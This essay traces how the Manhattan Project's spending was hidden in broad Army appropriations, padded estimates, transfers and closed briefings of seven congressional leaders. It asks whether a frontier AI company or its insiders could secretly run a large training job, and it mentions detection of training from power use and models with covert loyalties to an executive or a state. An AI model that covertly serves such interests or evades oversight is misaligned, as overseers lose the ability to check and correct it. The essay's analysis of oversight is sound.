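# How the Manhattan Project and later secret programs hid their spending, and whether an AI company could do the same

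## How public money is voted, and what a secret project has to hide

A black budget is government spending whose purpose, amount or existence officials keep out of the published budget. During the Second World War, the United States spent about two billion dollars on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and almost nobody in Congress knew what the money was for. After the war, secret spending became permanent in the United States and Britain. A few private companies, the frontier AI developers, now train the most capable AI models at great expense and mostly out of public view. Could the leaders of such a company, or a group of its employees, hide a large project in its spending as the wartime government did?

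Money leaves the US Treasury only under an appropriation, a law in which Congress lets the government spend a stated sum for a stated purpose. The first general appropriation act, passed in September 1789, set four sums totaling $639,000, including $137,000 for the Department of War. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reprints the act in its manual *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2016). The Military Appropriation Act, 1945 (U.S. Congress, 1944) fills more than twenty pages and lists each sum under a named heading, the appropriation title, such as "Engineer Service, Army" or "Expediting Production".

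### One dollar, from request to audit

Before 1921, departments generally made their own requests to Congress. Since the Budget and Accounting Act of that year, the President has submitted one budget for the whole government. For the fiscal year 1945, which ran from July 1944 to June 1945, officers in the Army's branches estimated how much money they needed, and their figures went up through the War Department to the Bureau of the Budget, the President's budget office (now the Office of Management and Budget). At this stage the officers knew what the money would buy, and the Bureau's examiners could find out by asking.

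Anyone who had only the printed budget knew less, especially in wartime. President Roosevelt's January 1942 budget gave only a total for defense because of the need for secrecy, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). For fiscal 1945, the Bureau left the detailed estimates of a list of agencies out of the regular budget and had those agencies submit them separately by March 1944. The list, which the CIA has since released, included the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime spy agency, but also civilian pilot training, so secrecy was probably not the only motive.

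The request then went to a hearing. The House Appropriations Committee divides its work among subcommittees, one of which then dealt with the War Department, and officials come before them to explain their costs and justify their requests. TIME's *Budget in Green* describes officials defending their sums to the House committee in secret session, which shut out the public but not the members who had to decide. Requests could be specific. The Navy Department Library's *Building the Navy's Bases in World War II* describes senators taking up the Navy's money on April 9, 1940, when the Navy had just asked for another $14,428,000 for shipbuilding facilities at various navy yards. A senator could ask which yards and what facilities. Congress still holds these hearings. The House Appropriations Committee's *Investing in Readiness* (2026) records that in April 2026 the defense subcommittee heard the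 Secretary of the Army and the acting chief of staff on their request for fiscal 2027.

Legislators have their best chance of learning what the money buys at this step, but very few of them take part. *Congress and the Army* (1943), a study of the ten fiscal years up to 1943, concluded that the House subcommittee on the War Department largely controlled the Army's money. The full committee usually reviewed the subcommittee's recommendations "only sketchily and hastily", and the Senate committee acted mostly as a court of appeal. An official who satisfied that small group, or shared a secret with it, had much less to fear from the other members of Congress, who voted on a title and a sum.

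After both houses pass the bill and the President signs it, the budget office releases the money in portions, usually by quarter, and the department authorizes its officials to spend it. One of these officials signs a contract. The official and the contractor know what is being bought, such as how many tons of pipe, and where it will be delivered, but neither needs to know what the pipe is for.

The auditor comes last, after the money has been spent. He ordinarily works from vouchers, which show what a payment bought and from whom, and checks the purchase against the appropriation's title. A law now known as the Purpose Statute, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, confines each appropriation to the "objects for which the appropriations were made". The auditor can learn a good deal from these checks, but during the war he had a great many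 vouchers to read. The Senate Finance Committee's *Report on Non-Defense Expenditures, 1942* remarked on the "enormous new load" of defense auditing that had fallen on the General Accounting Office, as GAO was then called.

Some money was voted as unvouchered funds, for which the auditor saw only a sum and a signature. Under the title "Contingencies of the Army", the U.S. Congress voted $24,000,000 that the Secretary of War could spend by certifying that the expense was "necessary for confidential military purposes". The government's accounting officers had to accept his decision. The amount was small compared with the more than four billion dollars that the same act provided for the pay of the Army.

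### Broad titles and movable money

Parts of the 1944 act are very specific. Congress allowed no more than $25 for catching a deserter, voted $54,500 for the bridges at Rock Island, and forbade the Army to buy butter substitutes except for cooking and a few special cases. Other titles are broad enough to cover almost anything. "Engineer Service, Army" provided $2,195,995,500 for equipment, maps, railroads, land and buildings, and the Army had to account for the money as one fund. Under "Expediting Production", the Secretary of War could pay for equipment, structures, land, the training of civilian workers, and any other purpose he judged desirable for speeding up military production. He did not need the President's approval for individual projects.

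A title that broad limits what an audit can find. The auditor asks whether a purchase falls within the title, and nearly any factory or piece of land does. GAO compares an official with discretion to a person standing in a circle, who may go anywhere inside it and breaks the law only by crossing the line. Congress draws a wide circle when it votes a lump sum for a loosely worded purpose. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that courts may not review how an agency divides up a lump sum, because Congress votes money in that form to let the agency adapt as circumstances change. Broad titles therefore have a legitimate purpose unrelated to secrecy, but they can also cover a secret project.

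Broad wording also attracts little attention. Catie Edmondson, who covers Congress for the *New York Times*, says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that she searches new spending bills for program names that sound interesting or odd. She says "expediting production" would not have caught her attention.

The printed sum did not always show how much money a title held. The act put $100 each under "Expediting Production", the Signal Corps, the Ordnance Department and several other titles. But Congress also let the Army keep using its 1944 appropriations for another year, merged with the new ones. The Army could move up to $6,420,033,705 of uncommitted money from eight titles, most of them $100 titles in the new act, to the one that paid the soldiers. Congress evidently expected billions to be left in those eight. None of this was secret, but a member who read only the new bill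 could not have worked out how much the Army had to spend.

Moving money from one title to another is called a transfer. Under the present rule, as GAO describes it, officials may transfer money only where a law allows it. This applies even to a temporary loan, and informal approval from some members of Congress is not enough. In 1944 Congress gave the Army fairly broad permission to make transfers. The Army could move up to 10 percent of the money in most titles to other titles if the Director of the Bureau of the Budget approved, provided that, with small exceptions, no title grew by more than 10 percent. It could therefore move about $220 million out of "Engineer Service, Army", although only a title at least as large as that one could have received all of it.

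Shifting money between activities within a single title is a reprogramming rather than a transfer. *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations* (Riccard and Fiorentino, 2023) explains that agencies may generally do this unless a law restricts it. Congress now often demands notice to its appropriations committees, however. The Defense Department uses "reprogramming action" for both, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The difference matters greatly for secrecy because a transfer changes the balance of two accounts and, under the 1944 act, needed a signature from outside the War Department, while moving money within one broad title changes no total.

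Congress can still provide money before asking how it will be spent. Bloomberg Government's *Limited Pushback Gives Trump Path to Full Defense Budget Control* reports that the Pentagon received over $150 billion from a recent tax-and-spending law, without going through the usual appropriations bills. Afterward, the heads of the defense committees told the department how they wanted it to use the money and asked for a spending plan.

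Even so, Congress voted specific amounts for specific accounts throughout the war, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so a secret project had to be funded from accounts that existed for something else. The larger budget in which officials hide spending is the host budget for that spending. The wartime host was the defense budget, where outlays rose from $25.7 billion in fiscal 1942 to $83 billion in fiscal 1945. The bomb's whole cost, spread over several years, was about a fortieth of the 1945 figure.

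### The amount, the purpose and the existence

"Secret spending" can mean that officials hide how much they spend, what they spend it on, or that the project exists at all. To see how much these differ, suppose a navy wants to build a $60 million station on a small island to listen for foreign submarines.

The navy might announce the station but refuse to give its cost. Foreign admirals would then know what and where it is, and they could guess the cost by counting the barges of cement.

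The budget might instead contain a line for "Island weather station, $60 million". The weather station is cover, a false but plausible purpose. The sum and the site are public, and the sum could expose the project, because a legislator who knows that weather stations cost about $2 million will want to ask what the other $58 million is for.

In a third version, the budget has no line for the island. The navy adds $20 million each to the lines for harbor repairs, fuel and training, and spends the extra money on the station. Someone reading the budget can't find the project or its price. But three hundred builders still take the ferry out every Monday, and a fishing crew can see that something is being built. An auditor who visits the harbors may also notice that they received $20 million less in repairs than the budget shows, and so find part of the amount without having heard of the island.

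Hiding a project thoroughly means dealing with several groups of people who notice different things, and what satisfies one group can alert another. For example, a cover story that makes the project sound cheap won't convince someone who has seen what it cost.

### What an AI training run is

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Specialized chips, often many thousands working together for weeks, adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, distinguishes pretraining on large amounts of text from the reinforcement learning that then teaches the model to write code, solve science problems and act as an assistant. A run uses chip time, electricity, data and the work of skilled staff, and the usual measure of its size is compute, the number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out.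 Most of the models that Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each, according to a co-founder cited in a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A chip that kept up 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to carry out 10^26, and 20,000 such chips would need about two months. People ask whether a company could train a model in secret because outsiders depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The same news report describes three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, that came to light when the company published charts of its progress in December. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs, and proposes that the public should know, among other things,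 how labs allocate their compute.

As on the island, the amount, the purpose and the existence of a run can be hidden separately. A company may admit to a run but not disclose its size, or describe a run meant to produce a new model as routine testing. The size is also open to argument, because it depends on which compute is counted. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on later stages and on data that other models generate, and regulators' rules often leave that compute out. The existence of a run is harder to deny because the chips draw power. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a method that looks for the regular pattern of training in a data center's electricity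 use. On simulated data, it caught at least 96 percent of runs whose operators made no effort to hide them, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

### Hiding by leaders and hiding from leaders

During the war, the President and the Secretary of War hid the Manhattan Project from most of Congress, the auditors and the public. This is concealment by leaders, in which the people in charge of an organization hide a project from those who are supposed to oversee them. In a company, those overseers would be any directors, shareholders, auditors and regulators who were not involved in hiding it.

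In concealment from leaders, a group inside the organization hides a project from its own superiors, and perhaps from outside overseers as well.

Leaders who hide spending use very different means from a subordinate who hides it from them. The 1944 act gave nearly all of its special spending powers to senior officials. The Secretary of War signed the certificate for confidential expenses and decided what would expedite production, and the Budget Director approved transfers. A colonel with a private project had none of these powers. He would have had to get his purchases past the Army's paymasters and then hope that no superior asked about them. Leaders can also tell their staff to stop asking questions, while a subordinate who says that to his superiors is likely to prompt an inquiry.

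The same gap exists in an AI company between a chief executive, who can assign chips to a project and restrict who hears about it, and a few engineers, who must take chip time from a supply their colleagues also use. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* gives a reason to care about both cases, because it concerns models that covertly advance a particular actor's interests, and its examples of such actors include an executive at an AI company and an adversary state. An executive might arrange the training with the company's full resources. Unless a foreign state had won over the leadership, it would need people inside who could hide the work from their own bosses.

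## 1939–1943: The bomb is paid for from Army money already voted

President Roosevelt and a few senior officials hid the cost of the atomic bomb, which was very small at first. In November 1939 the Uranium Committee, a small advisory body, recommended that the government buy four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The first federal money followed in February 1940. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, it was $6,000 and reflected official interest in experiments by the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard at Columbia University. They wanted to build a pile, a stack of uranium and graphite in which each atom that split would cause others to split. Fermi thought at the time that a bomb was unlikely.

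For the next two years the work was mostly laboratory research. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, a wartime agency under the engineer Vannevar Bush, took it over in November 1941. After the United States entered the war, money quickly stopped being the main difficulty. By the spring of 1942 the project had "plenty of money, but too little time", according to OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific information.

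### The Army takes over

Bush kept the group that discussed policy very small. *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (Bush, 1942), dated March 9, lists Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army's chief of staff George Marshall, the chemist James Conant and Bush himself. When the group had to consider funds, Wallace also invited Harold Smith, director of the Bureau of the Budget. The Army would have found it hard to draw large sums from other accounts without Smith's help.

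Two days later Roosevelt agreed to hand the project to the War Department, on the condition that Bush was certain the department had made adequate provision for "absolute secrecy" (*Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, 1942). The project's leaders thought the Army was better prepared than anyone else to enforce secrecy, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. They also needed factories, which the Army Corps of Engineers regularly built.

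The choice also placed the project inside a very large budget. Leslie Groves, who took charge of the project in September 1942, had been helping to run all Army construction at home and abroad. Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending* (2025) reprints parts of his memoir, in which he recalls that officials expected the whole bomb project to cost less than $100 million. That was more than almost any single job he supervised, but much less than the Army spent on construction in a normal week. This implies that the Army spent over $5 billion a year on construction, so the bomb's expected cost was less than 2 percent of one year's construction spending. Groves adds that nobody thought the cost would run into billions.

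After he took the new job, he also stayed in charge of building the Pentagon, which was nearly finished. He thought people would notice if he suddenly left, and several congressmen were taking an interest in the building.

### Bush's letter of December 1942

By December the estimate had risen to about $400 million. Bush (1942) gave two reasons for the increase in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*. In June, scientists had thought a bomb would need 5 to 10 kilograms of explosive material. They now thought an efficient one would need about 25, and the Army would have to build larger plants if it wanted a succession of bombs. Bush had also hoped to narrow four ways of making the material down to one or two within six months, but three remained. The production plants, including those for heavy water, accounted for about $280 million of the estimate. The rest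 was for raw materials, operation and everything else. Bush warned that nobody could yet estimate the total even approximately.

The Army had so far found $85 million, all from construction funds that the Chief of Engineers controlled. That was enough for the moment, but the Army now had to sign contracts for entire plants.

On December 16 Bush sent Roosevelt the report with a covering letter. He wrote that having to justify the project's money to an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" (quoted in Wellerstein, *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, 2011). He therefore recommended that Roosevelt ask Congress in the spring for the missing $315 million, to be spent at the president's discretion.

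Congress would still have voted the money under this plan, but no official would have had to explain it to a subcommittee, so members would have lost their best chance of finding out what they were paying for. Congress had already voted some money on similar terms in July 1942, when it provided an emergency fund that the President could spend on national security "without regard to the provisions of law regulating the expenditure of Government funds" (U.S. Congress, 1942). Bush's report mentioned funds under the President's control as one way to meet the immediate need.

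The other way was to commit money first and obtain it later. Federal law ordinarily forbids officials to sign contracts for more money than Congress has voted. Bush asked Roosevelt to let the Chief of Engineers exceed that limit and pay the bills from any funds he controlled, which could include the Corps's whole budget. A later appropriation would repay those funds.

Bush also wanted the government to take on all the contractors' risks, including claims brought many years later. The report did not and could not put a figure on this promise. One risk, which Bush considered very slight, was that an accident would destroy all life over a large area.

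Bush feared a hearing partly because Roosevelt wanted to keep the bomb secret from Germany, and any congressman who heard about it might repeat it. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says other correspondence shows that Bush also doubted any appropriations committee would see the bomb as a worthwhile gamble rather than science fiction.

This second motive for secrecy had little to do with Germany. A committee that fully understood the project might still have refused to pay for it, so secrecy protected the project from being turned down as well as from the enemy. Bush reported only an extremely small chance of regular bomb production before June 1944, and a good chance by the middle of 1945. Groves remembered telling Marshall that month that the chance of having a bomb during the war was about 60 percent, and one of the project's engineers told him that was too high. Those were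 poor odds for $400 million in the middle of a war, and the committee's job was to weigh such odds.

Roosevelt approved the program on December 28, 1942, authorizing full-scale plants for gaseous diffusion (a way of separating the useful form of uranium) and for plutonium, a smaller electromagnetic plant, and heavy water plants. Atomic Archive says he approved $500 million, but Bush asked for about $400 million in all in his report. Atomic Archive also describes the approval as the last in a series of commitments Roosevelt had made since 1939, each fairly small compared with the next. None of them had required a public decision about a two-billion-dollar weapon.

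### Which accounts paid

The best evidence of where the money came from is a February 1945 memo to Stimson from Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War. Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, wrote that it came from money Congress had appropriated to the Corps of Engineers and from "Expediting Production" money under his own supervision. He did not mention a special fund for the President to spend at his discretion. Apparently the Army kept using its ordinary appropriation titles after 1942, whatever Bush had recommended.

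Patterson did not say which of the Corps's titles he meant, but the main one was probably "Engineer Service, Army", listed under the Corps's heading in the appropriation acts. In one 1941 act, Congress gave it $61,118,970 in a single line with no further detail. By the 1944 act, it had grown to almost $2.2 billion. The title covered land, buildings, railroads and equipment, which make up most of a uranium plant, so the Army could have charged much of the work to it without falsely describing any purchase.

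Expediting Production suited the project even better because its wording was looser still. Patterson controlled the money and knew of the project, so the only superior he might have had to persuade or deceive was Stimson, who also knew. Groves remembered this money as some of the first the project used. Bush's report, written at the time, mentions only construction funds, so Groves may have had the order wrong.

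The construction funds are harder to trace. Groves discussed them in January 1965 in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*. He said that when he last testified about Army construction, the committee asked him whether the sum in the bill was enough. He answered that he would rather have a big reserve in case the military situation changed and he suddenly had to build more barracks. The chairman offered him another billion dollars, saying the committee could trust him not to spend it unless he had to. Groves said the Army started the bomb project with this surplus, but then hedged, "a lot of it came indirectly into that I think, but I don't know."

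Groves was probably right that the money came from construction funds, since Bush's report confirms this for the first $85 million. The only evidence for the extra billion, and for any connection between it and the bomb, is his memory of events more than twenty years earlier. If he remembered correctly, the committee had supplied the spare money openly and for an honest reason before anyone proposed to spend it on a bomb, so the Army only had to keep the money and did not need to invent a purpose for it.

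Groves also said that officials told the congressional committee they were going to "switch this money around", and that its leaders told the other members not to ask questions. His account fits 1944 and 1945, after Stimson had spoken to the leaders of Congress, better than 1942.

Groves had learned how broad budget titles work on a much smaller scale in the early 1930s, when he was a lieutenant testifying about the Army's bridge equipment before Congressman Ross Collins. Collins marked up the printed hearings in red pencil and came back the next year with questions. Groves promised that the Army would never again ask for money to develop a certain floating bridge. When Collins asked a year later where Groves had found the money for more work on it, he said it came under "development of miscellaneous engineer equipment", and Collins laughed. Collins also noticed that a railroad engineer had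 vanished from the payroll, which then listed every employee by name, and asked where Groves had hidden him. Groves had moved the man to another post. A patient reader who had the previous year's hearing could evidently catch a good deal, at least when the budget listed people individually.

### A $50 million item voted as $55 million

In the same interview, Groves explained how officials hide an item in an appropriations bill. If something costs $50 million, for example, the bill provides $55 million for it, and officials agree beforehand that the extra $5 million will go to the secret project.

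The imaginary navy used this method when it built its island station with money from harbor repairs. The bill contains no false item, because the $50 million purchase is real and somebody will deliver it. A member of Congress reading the bill would have to know the honest price to within 10 percent to notice anything, and in wartime even the people who drew up the estimates often didn't know it that precisely.

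But whoever prepared the estimate before somebody raised it knows that the true figure is $50 million. The auditor may also see $5 million of vouchers for goods that went somewhere unexpected. If the appropriation title is as broad as Expediting Production, the auditor has no grounds to object. If it is narrow, such as a title for barracks, the diversion breaks the Purpose Statute, even if a few members of Congress have privately agreed to it. Groves said that officials made "the proper arrangements" in advance, and those arrangements had to cover all these people.

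Groves offered these numbers as an illustration, not as a record of an actual item. At $5 million an item, the method would work badly for a project that grows. Officials would need to pad 17 items to raise the first $85 million, and 80 to raise the $400 million in Bush's estimate. Raising $2 billion would take 400 padded items, worth $22 billion in all, each with its own estimators and its own real price. Padding a few huge titles is much easier. If the Army had padded "Engineer Service, Army" in the 1944 act in the same proportion, about $200 million of that one title would have been available for the bomb.

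### From $100 million to $2 billion

The project cost about five times as much as Bush had told Roosevelt it would. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives a total of $1,889,604,000 through the end of 1945, while Atomic Archive gives about $2.2 billion. Wellerstein also separates plant costs from operating costs, so Bush's estimate for each kind of plant can be compared with what the Army spent. The official history from which he took the figures does not define "plant", but he thinks it probably means construction and other one-time costs.

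| Plant | Bush's estimate, December 1942 | Plant cost through 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion (Oak Ridge, Tennessee) | $150 million | $458 million |
| Plutonium (Hanford, Washington) | $100 million | $340 million |
| Electromagnetic (Oak Ridge) | $10 million | $301 million |
| Heavy water (several sites) | $20 million | $16 million |

The electromagnetic plant's cost grew the most, to about thirty times the estimate. Bush had planned only a small plant that would produce 100 grams of material a day, though he warned that the Army would probably enlarge it during construction. The diffusion and plutonium plants each cost a little over three times the estimate. Only heavy water cost less than estimated.

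Oak Ridge received 63 percent of the total, Hanford 21 percent, and Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, 4 percent. Most of the rest paid for raw materials such as uranium and for research elsewhere. Los Alamos cost about $74 million, less than the Army had already found by December 1942. If the project had needed only that laboratory, the Army could have paid for it from spare construction money without asking Congress for more.

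But Wellerstein calculates that about four-fifths of the money went to the plants that produced the explosive material, and that plant costs made up nearly three-quarters of the total. This made the project very expensive, but the money was easier to hide because much of it went on land, roads, housing and factories, which the Army was buying all over the country.

### Small in the war budget, large in its accounts

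The bomb took a very small share of what the United States spent on the war. Brookings puts its cost through August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, and the cost of the whole war at about $3.3 trillion. The share is therefore:

$20 billion ÷ $3,300 billion ≈ 0.6 percent

The project's share of war spending is nearly the same in the dollars of the time. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Groves's biographer Robert S. Norris cites a Pentagon estimate that the war cost $288 billion. The project's $1.89 billion was about 0.66 percent of that. By Brookings' figures, the Army spent more than three times as much on tanks as on the project.

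An average over the whole war understates the share in the busiest year, 1944. That year's exact share is uncertain, but it cannot have been very high. Patterson told a House subcommittee in February 1945 that the project had already spent $1.2 billion. Even if the Army had spent all of that in one year, it would have been 1.4 percent of the $83 billion in defense outlays for fiscal 1945. The share of War Department spending would have been higher, because the $83 billion included Navy spending.

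Someone looking at the total for national defense could not have spotted a sum of that size. But Congress voted money title by title, and the project was large enough to stand out within a single title. If it spent nearly all of its $1.2 billion after Roosevelt's approval in December 1942, it was using more than $500 million a year. That is close to a quarter of what Congress voted for "Engineer Service, Army" in 1944, and two and a half times what the Army could have got by padding that title by a tenth.

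The Army could not draw for long at that rate on money left over from projects that had cost less than expected. The Chief of Engineers could pay the bomb's bills from other accounts for a few months, but that money was needed for other work, and Bush's plan always assumed that Congress would repay it. Eventually the Army would have to ask for hundreds of millions of dollars above its visible needs, and someone would have to explain the request.

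According to Patterson's memo, when officials then asked for new appropriations, they sometimes mentioned the project in general terms to the House subcommittee in secret session, to explain why the Corps of Engineers and Expediting Production needed such large sums. The broad titles still hid the bomb from anyone who read the printed act, but no longer from the members who examined the request. Bush had wanted to avoid this kind of hearing, though he had been thinking of a request for $315 million, and the project needed several times that.

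In February 1945 even Expediting Production ran short, and Patterson had to ask another House subcommittee for permission to transfer money into it from other War Department titles. He may have needed permission because the 1944 act limited transfers, in most cases to a tenth of the receiving title. He told the subcommittee's members that the money was for a most secret project, on which the Army was working at the President's direction. When they asked how much it had cost, he told them, but he declined to answer several other questions. They raised no objection.

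## 1944–1945: Seven leaders of Congress are told, and others start asking

The Manhattan Project's security rules relied on compartmentalization, which meant telling people only what they needed to know for their own work. Groves applied this to members of Congress as well as to soldiers and officials, so even members of the appropriations committees were not entitled to know about the bomb. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the Army could follow this rule only while it paid for the project with money the War Department already had. By early 1944 the project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for fiscal 1945 alone, and to get Congress to vote the money, they had to tell someone there about the bomb.

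The project's leaders took the problem to Roosevelt, who told Stimson, Bush and Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties in both houses. Money was one reason for the briefings. Officials also had to start planning how to run the atomic program after the war, and Edmondson told Statecraft that some of them feared Germany was moving faster.

### The two briefings

On February 18, 1944, the three men met in the office of Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, with Rayburn, Democratic majority leader John McCormack and Republican minority leader Joseph Martin. Stimson went over the project's history, what it had cost so far and what it would cost to finish. Bush explained the science and how destructive the bomb would probably be, and Marshall described how it fitted into the Allies' strategy. According to Groves's memoir, quoted at length in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture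 of the United States* (Pry, 2010), Stimson also gave a rough date for the end of the work. The three congressmen then knew much more than most of the project's workers, who generally did not know what their own plant made.

They agreed at once. They thought the bomb was worth its high cost, and promised to get the money into the coming appropriations bill without explaining it further to the Appropriations Committee.

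Under the plan Groves described, the War Department would tell Rayburn in advance where in the bill it had put the money, and Rayburn would tell McCormack and Martin. The three leaders would then tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee that they had discussed the subject with Stimson and Marshall, and that nobody should question those items. Everyone else in Congress would hear only very general reasons for the special treatment.

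Under this plan, the few committee members would learn which items to leave alone without having to learn about the bomb. They had to trust their leaders, who had to trust Stimson. In a 1949 book that Pry quotes, Bush gave this trust as the reason Congress paid for the bomb. The leaders could hardly judge the science. Rayburn said afterward he had never heard of Bush before the meeting.

In 1942 Bush had doubted that any appropriations committee would accept the bomb as a worthwhile gamble. The leaders who quickly approved it faced an easier decision than a committee would have in 1942, so their approval is weak evidence that he had been too pessimistic. By February 1944 the Army had probably spent several hundred million dollars, and refusing more money would have left it with unfinished factories. Marshall's presence also helped. Edmondson says that Marshall made a big impression on the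 congressmen, and that Stimson wrote in his diary that he was disappointed when Marshall could not come to the Senate briefing.

That briefing took place in June. Major General George Richards, the War Department's budget officer, stood in for Marshall, and Stimson and Bush repeated their parts. Four senators attended: Alben Barkley, the majority leader; Wallace White, the minority leader; Elmer Thomas, who chaired the military subcommittee of the Senate Appropriations Committee; and Styles Bridges, its senior Republican. One got his invitation by telephone an hour beforehand, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going. Thomas wrote in his memoir that he had never heard the word "fission" before the meeting and that the size of the secret astonished him. The senators promised to help, keep silent, and prevent public discussion of what the money was for.

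Nobody from the House Appropriations Committee attended the February meeting, so Rayburn had to pass instructions to its members. In the Senate, Stimson himself told the two senators who would handle the Army's bill.

At least one of the seven may not have kept the secret. Rayburn told a historian that he once saw one of the briefed members talking to a reporter and looking guilty. Rayburn took the reporter aside and said that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter never did. The story is Rayburn's own and makes him look good, but it gives some support to Bush's original fear that congressmen would talk.

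### How much money, and how many members

Sources disagree about how much money the officials wanted. The National Counterintelligence Center gives the project leaders' estimate for fiscal 1945, which was at least $600 million. Statecraft gives $800 million as the amount Congress authorized in 1944, and Edmondson uses the same figure in describing her reporting. Neither figure appears in the appropriation act.

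The project's spending offers a rough check on the $600 million figure. After Roosevelt's approval, the Army spent roughly $560 million a year until early February 1945. From then until the end of 1945 it spent nearly $700 million more, or about $780 million a year. Fiscal 1945 overlaps both periods, so its cost probably fell between those two annual rates. The Army also ran short before the year was over, which suggests that $600 million was too low.

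Seven is a better count than eight for the members of Congress who officially learned about the weapon, unless somebody can identify another whom Stimson briefed. The official history names the three congressmen and four senators who attended the briefings, and Pry also counts seven. Statecraft's introduction says that the officials hid the money from all but eight legislators, and Edmondson says "seven or eight" in the interview, but neither names an eighth. Several others, who aren't included in the count, knew that the Army had a very expensive secret.

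### A clause for $100

Roosevelt signed the fiscal 1945 act, the Military Appropriation Act, 1945, on June 28, 1944, the same month as the Senate briefing. Edmondson identifies "Expediting Production" as the title that covered the bomb. That clause begins by exempting the Secretary of War from two older statutes, sections 3709 and 1136 of the Revised Statutes (U.S. Congress, *An Act Making appropriations for the Military Establishment*, 1944).

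Section 3709 generally required the government to advertise for bids before it bought supplies or services. If the Army had followed it, any firm could have read what the Army wanted to buy for its secret plants. An engineer might have learned a good deal about them from a notice for thousands of miles of unusual piping or for very large magnets.

Under Section 1136, the Army ordinarily could not put up a permanent military building until it had sent Congress detailed estimates and Congress had voted money specifically for it. Following this rule would have given the committees a list of the buildings at Oak Ridge and Hanford and their prices, which is close to what some congressmen later asked for and did not get.

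The exemptions would not have looked suspicious. The same act waives section 1136 for building military posts and section 3709 for hiring architects and engineers, and the Army needed both waivers to open even an ordinary shell factory quickly. Congress had waived these checks for the whole war effort, so nobody had to ask it to waive them for the bomb.

Because the clause appropriated only $100, the hundreds of millions for the bomb cannot have been new money under this title. Some of it presumably came from balances carried over from 1944, although Congress gave no figure for the Expediting Production balance. Statecraft's statement that the money was hidden in the clause is only loosely true, because the clause gave the Secretary permission to spend money that came from earlier appropriations or from other titles.

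Groves nevertheless remembered asking for new funds for fiscal 1945 and 1946, and said that officials hid these requests inside others. "Engineer Service, Army" could have held such a request. Of its nearly $2.2 billion, $1.8 billion was for a broad first part that covered equipment, maps, railroads and land, and only about $82 million was for constructing military posts. A congressman who looked up the construction figure would have thought the Army had almost stopped building, though it expected to spend at least $600 million on the bomb that year.

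The act lists the $24 million for confidential military purposes just above Expediting Production, so any member could see that the Army had a secret fund, see how large it was, and propose cutting it. The Expediting Production clause doesn't mention secrecy or contain an amount that anyone would want to cut.

The confidential fund was also much too small. The bomb cost $600 million a year, so the fund's $24 million would have paid for about two weeks of work. If the War Department had asked Congress to raise the fund to $624 million, every member who read the bill would have learned that a huge secret project existed, though not what it was. The fund's one advantage for the Army was that the auditors had to accept the certificate. The other clause had no such protection, so the Army still had to account for what it bought.

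Edmondson read the debates on the bill in both houses and found no questions about the item, though one senator objected to a provision that he thought had nothing to do with the military. She could not tell whether the leaders had quieted their colleagues beforehand or whether no one had noticed the item. It was for $100 in a bill worth many billions, so it was unlikely to start an argument.

### Closed sessions, off the record

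Despite the leaders' plan, the War Department still had to talk to the Appropriations Committee. Patterson wrote to Stimson on February 25, 1945, that he and Marshall had testified about the project off the record in closed sessions. They explained the Army's large requests in general terms, from which the members learned that an expensive project existed.

Because this testimony was off the record, the printed hearings would not contain it, and someone who searched them after the war could easily have concluded that the subject never came up. Pry cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that says "Congress was not informed" about the Manhattan Project. But Patterson had no reason to invent the testimony in a secret memo to his superior, who could have checked it with Marshall. His account is therefore better evidence of whether members knew of a secret project than the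 lack of any mention in the published record, though it doesn't show that he told any of them about a bomb.

Pry also quotes Senator Millard Tydings, who recalled in 1947 that Marshall once came before the Appropriations Committee, asked for a billion dollars, and asked the members not to inquire what it was for. In Tydings's account, the committee asked whether a billion would be enough. This resembles the story Groves told in 1965, in which a committee chairman pressed an extra billion on him for construction. Both men were speaking some years after the events they described, and Tydings said he was giving only the gist. Patterson's memo confirms that Marshall testified behind closed doors, so something like this probably happened, but the amount and the committee's eagerness may be exaggerated.

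By early 1945 members of Congress were also hearing about the project from constituents. According to Patterson, about 120,000 people worked at its sites, and some wrote or talked to their congressmen. He listed rumors of great waste and expensive housing, and noticed "growing restlessness and impatience" among members who could find out nothing officially. People in Tennessee and Washington State could see the construction, though the original plan had assumed that a congressman would learn about the project, if at all, from the bill.

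### The Truman Committee

The first serious inquiry came from the Senate, apparently in 1943. Senator Harry Truman, a Missouri Democrat, chaired a committee that looked for waste in war contracts. Late that year a newspaper columnist reported that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State. Patterson recalled that the committee had "made up its mind" to visit the installation at Pasco, the town near Hanford. The War Department refused to allow the visit, and Stimson exchanged letters with the committee. Pry writes that Stimson persuaded Truman to put off the inquiry until after the war.

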